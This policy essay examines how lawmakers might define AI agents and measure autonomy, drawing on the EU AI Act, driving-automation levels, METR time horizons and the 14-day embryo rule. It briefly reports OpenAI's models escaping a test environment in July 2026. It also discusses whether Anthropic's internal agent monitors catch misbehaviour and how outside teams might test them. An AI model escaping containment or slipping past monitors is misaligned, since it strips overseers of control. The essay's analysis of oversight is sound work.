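Before deciding whether something is an agent, a lawmaker has to decide what to examine, because an agent built on a language model has several layers. Reid and colleagues use the term "harness" for the software that runs the model in a loop, turning its output into actions and feeding the results back. The scaffold gives the model access to tools and memory. A company then deploys the whole system with particular permissions, perhaps alongside other agents.

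These layers can change independently. The same model becomes far more dangerous if a programmer who had only let it read someone's email also lets it send and delete messages. This change uses no training compute, so it does not count toward the compute thresholds in frontier AI laws. *Mind The Gap* (2026) makes a related criticism of principles agreed by the G7, a group of large rich democracies. It argues that aiming the principles at "the most advanced foundation models and generative AI systems" confuses a model's capability with the design of an agent. A less capable model with access to a company's bank account could fall outside the principles.

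*Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) found 83 definitions of AI systems and related terms but only 43 of models. For today's neural networks, it proposes that a model consists of its trained parameters and architecture, while a system adds other components, including an interface for input and output. By this definition, the harness and scaffold are part of the system.

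The boundary has already affected who was held responsible. A Chinese court convicted the developers of AlienChat, an AI companion app, of producing obscene material. According to Sun and colleagues, the court blamed the developers rather than the maker of the underlying model because components they had added led the model to produce the material. In Italy, by contrast, the problem may have remained in the model after the regulator acted against the service. The regulator banned ChatGPT in 2023 over concerns about personal data and later allowed it back with more disclosure, but that data may still have been inside the model.

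### Who carries the duties under the EU AI Act

Nannini and colleagues think the Act deliberately does not mention agents, because it regulates AI systems and not particular ways of building them. They argue that an AI agent meets every element of the Act's definition of an AI system. But an agent is not a model, so when an agent is built on another company's general-purpose model, the law regulates the agent and the model separately.

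Suppose one company trains a model, a second uses it to build an agent that ranks job applicants, and a retailer uses the agent to hire staff. Recruitment is a high-risk use, so all three have duties:

- The model's developer has the usual duties for general-purpose models, which include documenting the model and publishing a summary of its training data.
- The company that built the agent is the provider of a high-risk system. It must manage risks, keep logs, make human oversight possible and protect the agent against attack. It also needs the model developer's documentation to do this properly.
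- The retailer is the deployer, and must assign competent people to oversee the agent.

If the retailer used the same software to summarise meetings, transparency duties would apply at most. If the retailer bought a general office agent and started using it to rank applicants, Article 25 would make the retailer the provider of a high-risk system, with all of a provider's duties. The original maker would still have had to consider reasonably foreseeable misuse. Nannini and colleagues therefore advise companies that sell general-purpose agents either to block high-risk uses, by contract and in the software, or to design for the strictest rules that might apply.

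The company that builds the agent could also become a provider of the *model* by modifying it. Under the European Commission's non-binding guidelines, this happens if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Adding tools requires no such training, so a company could greatly increase what a model can do without taking on a model provider's duties.

The advantage of this arrangement is that nobody has to settle whether the hiring software is an agent, and attention goes to what the system does. Nannini and colleagues conclude that a provider's first task is to list the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and the people it affects. The disadvantage is that the high-risk list is organised mainly by field of use, so an agent that can delete a small company's files may do a lot of damage without being classed as high-risk. As of early 2026, the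 EU's AI Office had published no guidance specifically on agents, though it had confirmed that a model's autonomy and use of tools can help determine whether it poses systemic risk.

Teams of agents are harder to classify under the Act because it has no separate category for them. Kaptein and colleagues imagine a bank that must keep its advisers' confidential information from its traders. An advisory agent reads about a pending deal and then delegates a task to a trading agent. Neither agent breaks a rule individually, but together they breach the barrier between advisers and traders. Someone has to monitor both agents, and the bank can do so because it controls them.

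Reid and colleagues distinguish this situation from two others, one where several organisations' agents work under shared rules and one where agents meet on the open internet with no common authority. Treating a team of agents as one regulated system makes sense in the bank, but on the open internet there might be nobody who could carry out the duties.

### Profiles in place of a category

*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) describes agents by their autonomy, efficacy (roughly, how much a system can affect its surroundings), goal complexity and generality (how wide a range of tasks it can do), and combines these four dimensions into "agentic profiles". The ratings below are illustrative and do not come from the paper.

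| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | High | Low | Low | Low |
| Chatbot with web search | Low | Low | Medium | High |
| Driverless taxi | High | High | Medium | Low |
| Coding system | High | Depends on its permissions | High | Medium |

Profiles make some of the earlier disputes unnecessary. Nobody needs to decide whether the thermostat is "really" an agent, because its profile records that it is very autonomous but can do little. Profiles also show that a driverless taxi and a chatbot need different safeguards. The taxi can injure people, but its job is narrow enough for engineers to test thoroughly, while the chatbot has too many uses to test in full.

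A regulator would have trouble basing a whole law on these profiles. Four dimensions with five grades each would produce 625 possible profiles, too many to write separate duties for each. Adding the grades into one score would hide the differences that make profiles useful. Efficacy and autonomy also depend on settings that a customer can change in a minute. IMDA separates an agent's "action-space" (what its tools and permissions allow it to do) from its autonomy in deciding how to act. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* similarly treats autonomy as a choice designers can make independently of capability. A profile that a developer files before selling the system might therefore be wrong by the time a customer uses it.

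There is no agreement on the dimensions either. The OECD suggests classifying systems by autonomy, adaptiveness, field of operation and scale of impact. Only autonomy clearly appears on both lists, so drafters who stop trying to define "agent" might still disagree about which dimensions to use.

Single dimensions are easier to use. A law could require human approval for irreversible payments above a certain amount, a rule based on efficacy. It could also require broader testing for systems that do many kinds of work, a rule based on generality. IMDA already advises organisations to consider the range of an agent's actions, whether those actions are reversible and how autonomous the agent is. A company can assess these factors for its own software without giving it an overall grade.

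### The case for a simple category

A yes-or-no category is better when many people have to apply a rule quickly. A small business can find out whether it must register its software or tell customers they are dealing with an agent, and an inspector can check. If those duties are light, including some borderline scripts does little harm. Reid and colleagues' test is a good working definition for this purpose because they state what it is for, and most engineers could say whether their software has the loop.

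However, the right category may be legal rather than technical. Blycha and colleagues report that banks have begun to block outside AI agents from customers' accounts. A former head of AI at Morgan Stanley explained that banks have no agreed way to verify an agent, to know what the customer authorised or to decide who is liable if it goes wrong. These questions concern agency in the legal sense, and a bank needs them answered for any program presented as acting for a customer, including a script that does no planning.

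Companies will also try to stay outside any category that brings costly duties. If the law defined an agent as software that acts without human approval, a company could avoid the definition by having an employee click "approve" for each action. Kaptein and colleagues warn that a reviewer under time pressure may approve actions without properly checking them. A definition based on whether software can change other systems would be harder to avoid, because there are records of the software's permissions. It would not cover chatbots that only read and reply, but existing law can already deal with some of the harm they do, as the Air Canada case showed.

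## What is autonomy, and how can a rule measure it?

People use "autonomy" to mean what a system can do without help, what it may do without asking, or how closely people supervise it. These three can change independently. One scale can cover them all for a single well-understood task such as driving, but a rule for general software will usually work better if it names the actions that need a person's approval.

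Suppose an engineer uses a coding agent that could repair most faults by itself. Her company's settings make it wait for her approval before every edit, but she has started clicking "approve" without reading. The agent has high ability, little permission and almost no supervision. Her colleague lets the same agent edit files freely, but he watches it work and has stopped it twice. His agent has more permission than hers and much closer supervision. If a law required only "low autonomy", it would be unclear which of them was complying.

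### Six levels for cars

Regulators have dealt with this problem longest in driving. SAE International, an engineering association, published six levels of driving automation in 2014 and has revised them since.

| Level | What the car does | What the human does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gives warnings or brief emergency help | Drives |
| 1 | Steers or controls its speed | Does the rest of the driving |
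| 2 | Steers and controls its speed | Watches the road constantly |
| 3 | Does all the driving in certain conditions | Takes over when the car asks |
| 4 | Does all the driving in certain conditions, and stops safely if something goes wrong | Nothing, in those conditions |
| 5 | Drives anywhere a person could | Nothing |

A car's level depends on how its maker meant the car and the human to share the work, not on how well the car drives. A car designed to cross a city with nobody watching is level 4 even if it drives badly, while an excellent one whose driver must keep watching is level 2.

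The step from level 2 to level 3 matters most for liability. If a car in a motorway traffic jam hits the vehicle in front while the person behind the wheel is watching a film, she is at fault at level 2, because watching the road was her job. At level 3 the car was driving, and she could look away until it asked her to take over, so the blame shifts towards the manufacturer. SAE's standard does not assign liability, which depends on national law. Germany, for example, amended its road traffic law in 2017 to let people behind the wheel of level 3 cars turn their attention away from the road.

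Marketing has blurred this step. Tesla sold level 2 systems as "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving", while instructing drivers in its manuals to keep watching the road. In December 2025 California's motor vehicle department adopted a judge's finding that these names had misled buyers.

Drivers also blurred the distinction between driver assistance and self-driving. After a 2016 crash in Florida killed a Tesla driver, investigators found that his hands had been on the wheel for only 25 seconds of the 37 minutes that the system was steering.

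In a 2022 survey by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research group, 42 per cent of people who used Tesla's Autopilot said they were comfortable treating their cars as fully self-driving. Courts have begun to divide the blame for crashes between drivers and carmakers. In August 2025 a Florida jury held Tesla one-third responsible for a fatal crash in which a driver using Autopilot was reaching for his dropped phone.

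### Britain's self-driving test

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses a single legal test instead of the SAE levels. A car passes if its maker designed a feature to drive it with no one controlling the car or monitoring it "with a view to immediate intervention in the driving of the vehicle", and if the feature can do this safely and legally. The government can then authorise the car as self-driving, and can limit the authorisation to certain places and conditions.

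The Act assigns responsibility to three kinds of people or organisations:

- The **authorised self-driving entity**, usually the manufacturer or software developer, must make sure the car continues to pass the test.
- The **user-in-charge** is a person in the car who could take over. Prosecutors generally can't charge this person over how the car drives itself, but the user-in-charge must respond if the car asks for a takeover, and remains responsible for matters such as insurance.
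- A **licensed operator** oversees journeys that have no user-in-charge, such as those of a driverless taxi.

This arrangement separates ability, permission and supervision. The car must be able to drive safely, the authorisation specifies where it may do so, and the test assumes that nobody is watching the road. SAE's levels have no safety requirement, and the maker decides which level its system is designed for. Under the Act, an official decides whether to authorise the car, and a named organisation is answerable if it runs a red light. The Act also creates offences for marketing that could make people think an unauthorised car can drive itself.

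The test still requires judgement, because someone has to decide what level of safety is enough. The Act requires vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, which is hard to measure. The Act's benefits are also largely unproven, since the government planned to bring it fully into force only in the second half of 2027.

### Five roles for the user of an agent

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang propose a scale of autonomy for software. They define autonomy as the extent to which a developer has designed an agent to operate without its user's involvement, and name each level after the user's role. Their running example is an agent helping with a report on the economic effects of generative AI.

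| Level | User's role | How they produce the report |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and directs the work, and the agent suggests searches or summarises on request |
| 2 | Collaborator | They share the plan and the tasks, and the user can take over any of the agent's work |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and does the work, but asks for advice and preferences |
| 4 | Approver | The agent asks only when it is stuck or before actions that need approval |
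| 5 | Observer | The agent does everything, and the user can only read its logs or switch it off |

The same model with the same tools could work at any of these levels. Feng and colleagues separate autonomy from what an agent's tools allow it to do, as Singapore's framework does. An agent that can use only a calculator may run all day unsupervised, while one with many powerful tools may stop constantly for feedback.

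"Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents" suggests that a government agency, non-profit or company issue "autonomy certificates", each stating the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate. A developer would submit the agent with an "autonomy case", or evidence that it stays at or below the claimed level. The certifier would run its own private tests before issuing the certificate. The developer would need to renew the certificate after giving the agent a new tool, such as access to a database, or moving it to a different environment.

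To assign a level, an assessor would choose a pass mark and run the agent on a set of tasks with no help. If the agent passes, it is at level 5. If not, a standby user gives more help in each round, starting with approvals, then advice, then closer help, until the agent passes. The assessor then reads the logs of that help to decide the level.

Two assessors could easily disagree about an agent's level. Suppose an agent completes 72 per cent of tasks alone, 84 per cent with approvals and 93 per cent with advice. A pass mark of 70 per cent puts it at level 5, 80 at level 4 and 90 at level 3. The assessors could also interpret the logs differently. If the agent proposes using data from 2023 and the user replies that the 2024 data are better, one assessor might record a rejected request for approval and another a consultation.

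A deeper difficulty is that this procedure mostly measures ability. A poor agent would need a lot of help to pass, so it would get a low autonomy level even if nothing stopped it from acting alone. Certifiers should worry most about a bad agent that doesn't wait for help. They would therefore also need to check that the agent cannot proceed without the user when its certificate requires the user's involvement.

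### What does "varying levels of autonomy" exclude?

The EU's AI Act covers systems "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy", without setting a minimum. Nannini and colleagues read this as including everything from an agent that needs confirmation for each action to one that needs none. They set aside as science fiction a system that changes its own goals or field of use without any outside control.

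The phrase excludes very little. The European Commission's guidelines leave out systems that work only with full manual human involvement. A surgical robot whose arms copy the surgeon's hand movements might be an example, but it would probably fall outside the Act anyway because it doesn't infer anything.

Autonomy matters more later in the Act, which requires human oversight of a high-risk system to be proportionate to its risks, level of autonomy and context of use. According to Nannini and colleagues, a draft European standard on risk management also requires providers to take the level of autonomy into account. Providers therefore have to consider how autonomous their systems are, but the Act gives them no scale for measuring autonomy.

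### Measuring ability: time horizons

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, publishes the best-known measure of what agents can do unaided. It pays skilled people to attempt tasks, mostly in software, and records how long successful attempts take. It then runs an AI agent on the same tasks, usually six times each, and fits a curve relating the agent's success rate to the time people took. The 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts the agent will succeed half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) added tasks that would take people far longer than the earlier ones.

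A horizon of 27 hours, to take an illustrative figure, would not mean that an agent could safely work alone for that long. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the figure describes the difficulty of a task, and that agents usually finish several times faster than people do. Nor is 50 per cent reliable enough for much delegated work. The curve has roughly this form, where *t* is the human time, *h* is the horizon and *k* sets how steeply success falls:

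success rate = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*)

With a horizon of 27 hours and an invented *k* of 0.9, the agent would succeed 80 per cent of the time on tasks of about 6 hours, and 98 per cent of the time only on tasks of about 21 minutes. Even the 21-minute figure would be a guess. According to a note by one of the method's main authors, METR (2026), measuring a 99 per cent horizon would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths.

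The horizons are also imprecise. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error in the human times, as large as the usual difference between people, would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. A true horizon of 27 hours could then be estimated at anywhere from about 12 to 62. The rate of improvement hardly changed in the same analysis, so the measure is much better for following a trend than for deciding whether one model has crossed a legal threshold. Equal multiples also don't represent equal steps in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, calculated that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

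Results in software may not apply to other work. In its January note, METR put time horizons for visual computer tasks at 40 to 100 times lower than those for software. In the November tests, METR's staff found none of the model-designed evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that METR-style time horizons at 80 per cent success are 33 times longer than the horizon OpenAI found in its own work, and 41 times longer than Google's. Naam inferred the METR-style figures from a different capability index, so the ratios are weak evidence against METR's direct measurements. But METR also finds that agents do worse on messier tasks.

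### Measuring practice: approvals, interruptions and monitors

For *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic timed how long its coding agent, Claude Code, worked for real users before it finished, asked a question or the user stopped it. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but by early January the longest 0.1% of turns lasted more than 45 minutes. Anthropic warns against comparing these times with METR's, which come from tests with no human interaction and no real consequences.

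New users let the agent act without any manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, and users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40 per cent. But experienced users interrupted it more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for newer users. They gave the agent more permission and seem to have watched it more actively, which a count of approvals alone would not have shown. This behaviour is also hard to place on the five-level scale, because a user who approves nothing looks like an observer but is closer to a consultant if they can interrupt and redirect the agent.

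In September 2026 Anthropic published figures on AI agents working inside the company. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that the company also described its methods so that other laboratories could use them. *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* (박, 2026) reports that about 30,000 agents were active at once on the company's busiest internal platform in August. Automated monitors covered all the agents' actions and blocked 0.002 per cent of them. People reviewed about 50 cases a week.

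Those figures show that monitoring was extensive, but not that it worked. A very low blocking rate could mean that the agents behaved well or that the monitors missed things. As 박 notes, outsiders would need to know how often the monitors catch misbehaviour that testers already know about, and independent teams would have to try to get past the monitors. Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access to its internal systems, which could provide some of this evidence.

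*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) argues that capability benchmarks may not reflect how much work AI does in practice, and proposes tracking automation and oversight directly. Even with both benchmarks and direct tracking, a regulator would not know how much harm a particular agent could do before someone stopped it, because METR's tests have no real victims and Anthropic's averages can hide a few badly supervised agents with access to something important.

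### One scale or a list of permissions?

A single scale works fairly well for cars because they all do the same job, and the main legal question is whether a person has to watch the road. Software agents do many jobs. One might be allowed to spend £10,000 but not to run code, while another can run any code but has no access to money. It is hard to say which is more autonomous, and a regulator has little reason to decide.

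Rules should therefore specify an agent's permissions. A company might have to get a person's approval before an agent spends more than £500 in a day, runs code outside a sealed test environment or deletes customer records. Using a daily total prevents an agent from getting around the spending limit by splitting a large payment into small ones. Inspectors can check such limits in the software's settings. Nannini and colleagues recommend enforcing limits on an agent's access outside the language model, so that a payment system, for example, blocks an unauthorised transfer regardless of the model's output.

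A list of permissions will miss new kinds of action, and two permissions that are harmless separately can be dangerous together, such as reading confidential files and sending email. Permission to run code is especially broad, because a program can often send messages, delete files or make payments. Regulators would need to update the list and treat permission to run code that can reach outside systems as a major permission in its own right.

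Requiring approval also does little good if the reviewer has no time to think. If an agent asks one employee to approve 1,000 actions in an eight-hour day, she has less than 29 seconds for each. A rule could limit approval to the few actions that matter most, and require companies to test reviewers by occasionally inserting requests they should refuse. The share of these requests that reviewers refuse would measure supervision more directly than the number of actions they approve.

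A scale like Feng and colleagues' could still help buyers compare products, or help developers explain how they expect people to use an agent. For legal duties, the British approach to cars is a better model, because it specifies what the system may do, where it may do it, and who is responsible when nobody is monitoring it.

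## Which methods carry over from science to AI rules, and where does the comparison fail?

Most of the methods biologists and physicians use to work with disputed definitions could help with AI rules. They need to be adapted first because companies, unlike bacteria, can change their behavior in response to a definition. The closest precedent is a limit on embryo research, which British lawmakers openly described as a regulatory line and not a discovery about embryos.

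### The 14-day limit on embryo research

In 1982, four years after the first IVF baby was born, the British government set up a committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock to advise on fertility treatment and embryo research. Some people believed that an embryo had the same moral status as any other human, while others saw only a collection of cells. In its 1984 report, the committee asked "how it is right to treat the human embryo" and set aside the questions of when life or personhood begins (Nuffield Council on Bioethics, *The 14-day rule for embryo research*, 2025). The committee recommended allowing research for up to 14 days after fertilisation.

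*How and Why to Replace the 14-Day Rule* (Chan, 2018) traces the limit to the committee's wish to be certain that no embryo could feel pain. The committee took the age at which the nervous system starts to form, about 17 days, and subtracted a few days. The primitive streak, a band of cells that marks the future axis of the body, also appears at around two weeks, and until it forms an embryo can still split into twins. Chan calls the limit a policy compromise between groups whose moral views could not be reconciled. The committee did not claim that an embryo acquires moral status on day 14.

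Warnock (2017) accepted that the charge of arbitrariness was "partly justified", since a slightly different number would have served as well, but she defended counting days instead of relying on a stage of development. If the law had used a stage alone, a researcher accused of keeping an embryo too long could have argued that it was developing unusually slowly, and each case would have needed expert investigation, whereas "everyone can count up to 14". Parliament made the 14-day limit law in 1990, with criminal penalties and a regulator, the HFEA, to inspect laboratories' records. The Act also uses a stage, but only to end research earlier. Research must stop when the primitive streak appears or at day 14, whichever comes first, so a slowly developing embryo gets no extra time.

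For 26 years the limit barely restricted researchers, because nobody could keep an embryo alive that long. In 2016 teams in Cambridge and New York grew embryos for about 13 days and destroyed them to stay within it. Scientists soon began asking for a longer limit. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to report from an independent ethics body*, the ethicist Anna Smajdor suggests that the limit was perhaps never a moral constraint, only "a pragmatic symbol of what the public would accept". Chan thinks that having some limit, with a regulator and penalties behind it, mattered more than where it fell, because it let research go ahead in a divided society. That is a real achievement, but Smajdor's point means that the limit's long success is weak evidence about how such a line holds up once it stops people from doing what they want.

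The pressure to move the limit has grown since:

- In May 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research, whose guidelines many countries follow, dropped its own 14-day limit, as Genetic Literacy Project's *International guidance limiting human embryo research to 14 days has been relaxed* (2021) reports. It recommended case-by-case review instead.
- In 2023 the Health Council of the Netherlands proposed 28 days, according to Bristows' *Human embryo research*.
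- The HFEA proposed the same figure in 2024, according to PET's *UK regulator recommends extending human embryo research limit to 28 days*.
- In December 2026 the Nuffield Council on Bioethics (2026) recommended a maximum of 30 days. Anyone wanting to go beyond day 14 would have to justify a time limit for the particular project, which the HFEA would enforce as a condition of the licence.

The Nuffield proposal sets a fixed maximum that anyone can check and leaves room for individual judgement below it. Warnock had wanted to keep the 14-day limit for the time being, for political reasons. She thought only a "fixed and invariable obstacle" could answer people who feared a slippery slope.

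A longer limit would not help with embryo models, which are embryo-like structures that researchers grow from stem cells. Chan points out that they have no "day zero" to count from, because no egg has been fertilised. In 2023 a team at the Weizmann Institute in Israel grew models that resembled 14-day embryos after only eight days. A 14-day limit counted from the start of the experiment would have allowed the team six more days.

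In 2016 the stem-cell society tried to extend the limit to structures with the potential to become a human organism. Chan objects that the only way to find out whether a structure has that potential is to let it develop past the limit. AI regulators face a similar problem, because nobody can measure what a model can do until a company has trained it.

In its 2021 guidelines, the society divided embryo models into "integrated" ones, which represent the whole embryo with its supporting tissues, and "non-integrated" ones, which needed less review. It dropped this distinction in 2025 and now mostly regulates what researchers do with a model rather than what kind of model it is. All three-dimensional models need a scientific rationale, a defined endpoint and suitable oversight, and researchers must not put any of them in a womb or grow them to the point of potential viability.

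### Six methods and the cases against them

One method is to **fix the criterion and leave the concept open**, as the 14-day limit on embryo research and the American statute on death both did. The death statute is also the best evidence against this method. It didn't explain why the brain mattered, so when doctors found that some brain-dead patients still regulate their hormones, nobody could use the statute to work out whether that function counted. Lawmakers can leave a concept open more safely if they state what the criterion is for.

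**Different definitions can serve different purposes.** European safety law treats viruses as micro-organisms whether or not virologists do, and chemists and mission planners use different definitions of life. Knuuttila and Loettgers think some definitions of life help specialists from different fields communicate. The OECD's definition of an AI system can do the same and still be a poor basis for legal duties. This method fails where people need a single answer. A patient can be dead in New York and alive in New Jersey, which is awkward because inheritance, insurance and criminal charges may depend on the answer. Much less depends on whether two laws define an AI system the same way, although companies would have to check both.

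**A law can let experts revise its tests without new legislation.** The phrase "accepted medical standards" let American doctors tighten their examination for brain death several times. But they also used that freedom to adopt a guideline that no longer matches the statute, and hospitals applied the standards unevenly. Someone other than the experts therefore has to decide whether a revised test still fits the law.

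**Setting a number where the data show a gap** is the method with the least to offer AI rules, because companies train models of many sizes and the next release can fill any gap. In the obvious scientific example, the 95 per cent line for bacterial species, microbiologists chose the number first and looked for the gap afterwards.

**One method is to choose which error to risk.** Scientists advising NASA decided that it was better to miss life than to announce it falsely, and doctors must not declare death if the tests leave doubt. But scientists on the Viking mission did not know that their instrument might be destroying organic matter, so they could not tell how large their risk of a miss was.

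**Regulators can settle borderline cases with a list or a ruling.** The EU used a list for prions, and the United States used an expert ruling for the red wolf. But US agencies still have no settled rule on hybrids, and a list would have weakened the Biological Weapons Convention, which has to cover agents that nobody has discovered yet. Lists work best for things that stay the same, so they are less suited to software, which a company can change overnight.

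The table applies each method to one AI rule.

| Method | Rule | What would change | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix the criterion | Colorado's law on automated decisions | An output would "materially influence" a decision if the person deciding saw it first | Covers scores that people saw and ignored |
| Different definitions | EU rules on credit scoring | They would cover any statistical model that scores applicants, even if it is not an "AI system" | Lenders would have two definitions to check |
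| Expert revision | California's SB 53 | A state body would decide each year which operations count towards 10^26 | Companies would have less certainty |
| A number at a gap | The EU's line at 10^25 operations | The Commission would move it to a range with few models | The gap might soon close |
| Choice of error | SB 53's definition of an incident | Developers would report a model's escape from a test environment even if nobody was hurt | More reports of minor events |
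| List or ruling | EU guidelines on "AI system" | Companies could get a binding, published ruling on a product | Rulings would lapse when products changed |

The change to incident reports seems the most useful of these. It doesn't require a new theory of what a frontier model is, and it would have covered the escape of OpenAI's models in July 2026. The Colorado change would also help, because software can record whether a recruiter opened a score, but only the recruiter knows how much the score affected the decision.

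### French companies with 49 employees

None of the six methods was designed to classify things that benefit from being misclassified. French labour law shows what can happen when there is such a benefit. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) lists eight duties that begin or grow when a company reaches 50 employees. For example, the company must set up a works council with a budget of at least 0.3 per cent of the payroll, a health and safety committee, and a profit-sharing plan.

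Using tax data, Garicano and colleagues found a bulge of companies with just under 50 employees and a sharp drop at 50. About 12 per cent of companies with 49 employees stayed at that size for two years running, compared with 4 per cent of those with 47 and 2 per cent of those with 52. The companies just below the threshold were also unusually productive, as you would expect if some had chosen not to grow. In the economists' main estimate, the rules cost France 3.4 per cent of GDP.

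The companies had reported their own size. Askenazy, Breda and colleagues (2022), in *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees*, recalculated the figures from payroll records, using the same definition of size, and the spike at 49 disappeared. The share of companies that under-reported their workforce jumped from about 50 to 70 per cent at the threshold. Companies with 50 employees were especially likely to leave out one, companies with 51 to leave out two, and so on, which is hard to explain as careless counting.

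Under-reporting also seems to have worked, since the share of companies with a works council rose from about 25 to 60 per cent when the *declared* number of employees passed 49. Garicano and colleagues had noticed a smaller jump in payroll data, and argued that their cost estimate depended mainly on the shortage of companies at all sizes above the threshold. But that estimate assumes companies above the threshold obey the rules, and Askenazy and colleagues show that many avoided them by declaring too few employees.

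The French evidence shows more clearly that companies misreport than that they stay small. This matters for SB 53, whose test relies on the developer's own count of operations. The remedy is to rely on records kept for another purpose. French payroll records are hard to falsify because social security contributions depend on them and errors bring heavy fines. For AI, an inspector could compare a developer's count with its cloud bills and electricity use.

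Better records would not stop a developer from actually ending a training run just below the threshold. Lawmakers can make that less attractive by adding duties in steps as training compute rises, so that no single step adds much. For instance, a developer might have to notify the state at 10^25 operations and publish reports only at a higher level.

Biologists face this problem to some extent too. Chan describes a proposal to make embryo research acceptable to people who value an embryo's potential, by altering the embryos so that they could never develop fully. Nobody showed that this could be done, but it was an attempt to redesign an organism to fall outside a category.

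### Too fast, and with no natural boundary

Neurologists published American guidelines on brain death in 1995, 2010 and 2023. AI rules would have to be revised more often. Researchers could not grow human embryos for close to 14 days until 26 years after the 14-day limit became law, but a model passed the threshold of 10^26 operations only 16 months after President Biden's order set it. If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold each year, a threshold is 36 times too high after two years.

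Officials can sometimes update definitions as technology changes. Delange (2026) reports in *UK to update regulatory definition of gene therapy medicines* that the UK plans to widen its legal definition to include some genome editing treatments and some therapies made from synthetic genetic material. For AI, a threshold that changes automatically unless a regulator intervenes may work better, much as some tax allowances rise with inflation. A threshold that started at 10^26 in January 2027 and fell sixfold a year would be about 1.7 × 10^25 in 2028 and 2.8 × 10^24 in 2029. That would suit a law concerned with a fixed level of danger, but it would also cover more and more harmless models. The sixfold estimate could also be badly wrong, so someone would still have to check it.

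The lack of a natural boundary is a less serious objection. Human choices create AI categories, so research may have no natural boundary to find, but the 14-day limit on embryo research and the adult age of 18 don't depend on one. The lawyer Hank Greely, quoted in the Center for Genetics and Society's *The Push to Change the 14-Day Rule*, calls human development "a seamless process" and thinks people need to draw lines especially where nature has none.

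Such a line needs a reason that people can examine and a procedure they accept. Warnock doubted that Parliament would have allowed embryo research if the ideas had come from scientists alone, and credited an independent committee that included many non-scientists. The threshold of 10^26 operations was not based on a comparable inquiry, so it is harder to defend when somebody asks why it isn't 10^25.

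Lawmakers can learn from how a dispute over a definition was settled even if the settlement is unfinished. Virologists, for example, classify new viruses without having decided whether any virus is alive. A sceptic could object more strongly in the case of death, because the attempt to revise the American statute defining it broke down in 2023 and left doctors and the law further apart. That failure is a reason for lawmakers writing a definition to agree at the outset on how it will be revised, while the parties still need each other's votes.

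### Can American agencies still revise a definition?

From 1984, under the *Chevron* doctrine, federal judges in the United States accepted an agency's reading of an unclear statute if it was reasonable. The Supreme Court ended this in June 2024 in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, and judges must now decide for themselves what such statutes mean. In the introduction to their handbook, Cavello and colleagues conclude that lawmakers can no longer leave important definitions to executive agencies.

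The Supreme Court said that a statute may expressly give an agency the power to define a term, in which case judges check that the agency stayed within that power and gave good reasons. Congress could still let a named agency define "frontier model" by regulation, within stated limits. An agency is in a weaker position when it interprets a phrase Congress left vague, as the 1996 policy on "distinct population segments" of animals did. A judge would owe that policy less deference today. Judges also still tend to defer to agencies on questions of fact, such as how many operations a training run used.

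The decision concerns federal agencies, so it does not directly restrict California, Colorado or the European Commission. In California the obstacle was political. Legislators removed the attorney general's power to update SB 53's definitions, which a court ruling can't explain and better drafting wouldn't have prevented.

### The case for leaving AI undefined

Waller, a researcher at the University of Bradford, argues that lawmakers don't need to define AI. Researchers coined the term in 1956 as a name for a field of study, like "physics", and people later mistook it for the name of a thing. Waller would regulate activities that may harm others, in fields such as medical diagnosis, hiring or policing, whatever technology people use. Cavello and colleagues make a similar case in the last chapter of their handbook. They point out that discrimination, deception and unsafe products seldom originate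 with AI, though it often makes them more common or harder to detect. A law that describes today's technology can also go out of date. Early US telecommunications law was drafted with voice calls in mind, and officials later struggled to classify data networks.

This approach works well when the harm is familiar and someone can identify who caused it. New York outlawed sexual deepfakes without defining AI, and a tribunal held Air Canada responsible for its chatbot's statements without deciding what a chatbot is. The EU would also have avoided its argument over logistic regression this way, at least for credit, because a rejected borrower has the same complaint whatever method the lender used.

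It works less well when a law has to apply before anyone is harmed. A duty to test a model or report on it before release must specify which models it covers. Waller thinks laboratory experiments need not generally concern regulators until they leave the laboratory, but in July 2026 OpenAI's models got out of a test environment without anyone deciding to release them. Waller's comparison with nuclear physics also supports earlier regulation. Lawmakers had no need to regulate E = mc², but nuclear law defines materials such as plutonium and enriched uranium, and inspectors track them long before anyone builds a bomb.

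Laws that regulate how AI is used also face disputes over definitions. After Colorado shifted its focus from the technology to its effects, people argued instead about what "materially influence" means.

British embryo law contains both rules that depend on a definition of an embryo and a rule that does not. The 1990 Act defined an embryo in terms of fertilisation, which cloning does not involve, and in 2003 the country's highest court had to rule on whether the Act covered cloned embryos. It decided that it did. Two years later a parliamentary committee called the attempt at a definition "counter-productive" (quoted in Times Higher Education, 2005). It preferred to specify which embryos doctors may implant, and in 2008 Parliament adopted a rule of that kind. A clinic can follow that rule without knowing whether some new structure is an embryo, because it may implant only what is on the permitted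 list. But the committee still wanted to regulate other embryos in research, and a laboratory growing a model from stem cells has to know whether the model counts as an embryo.
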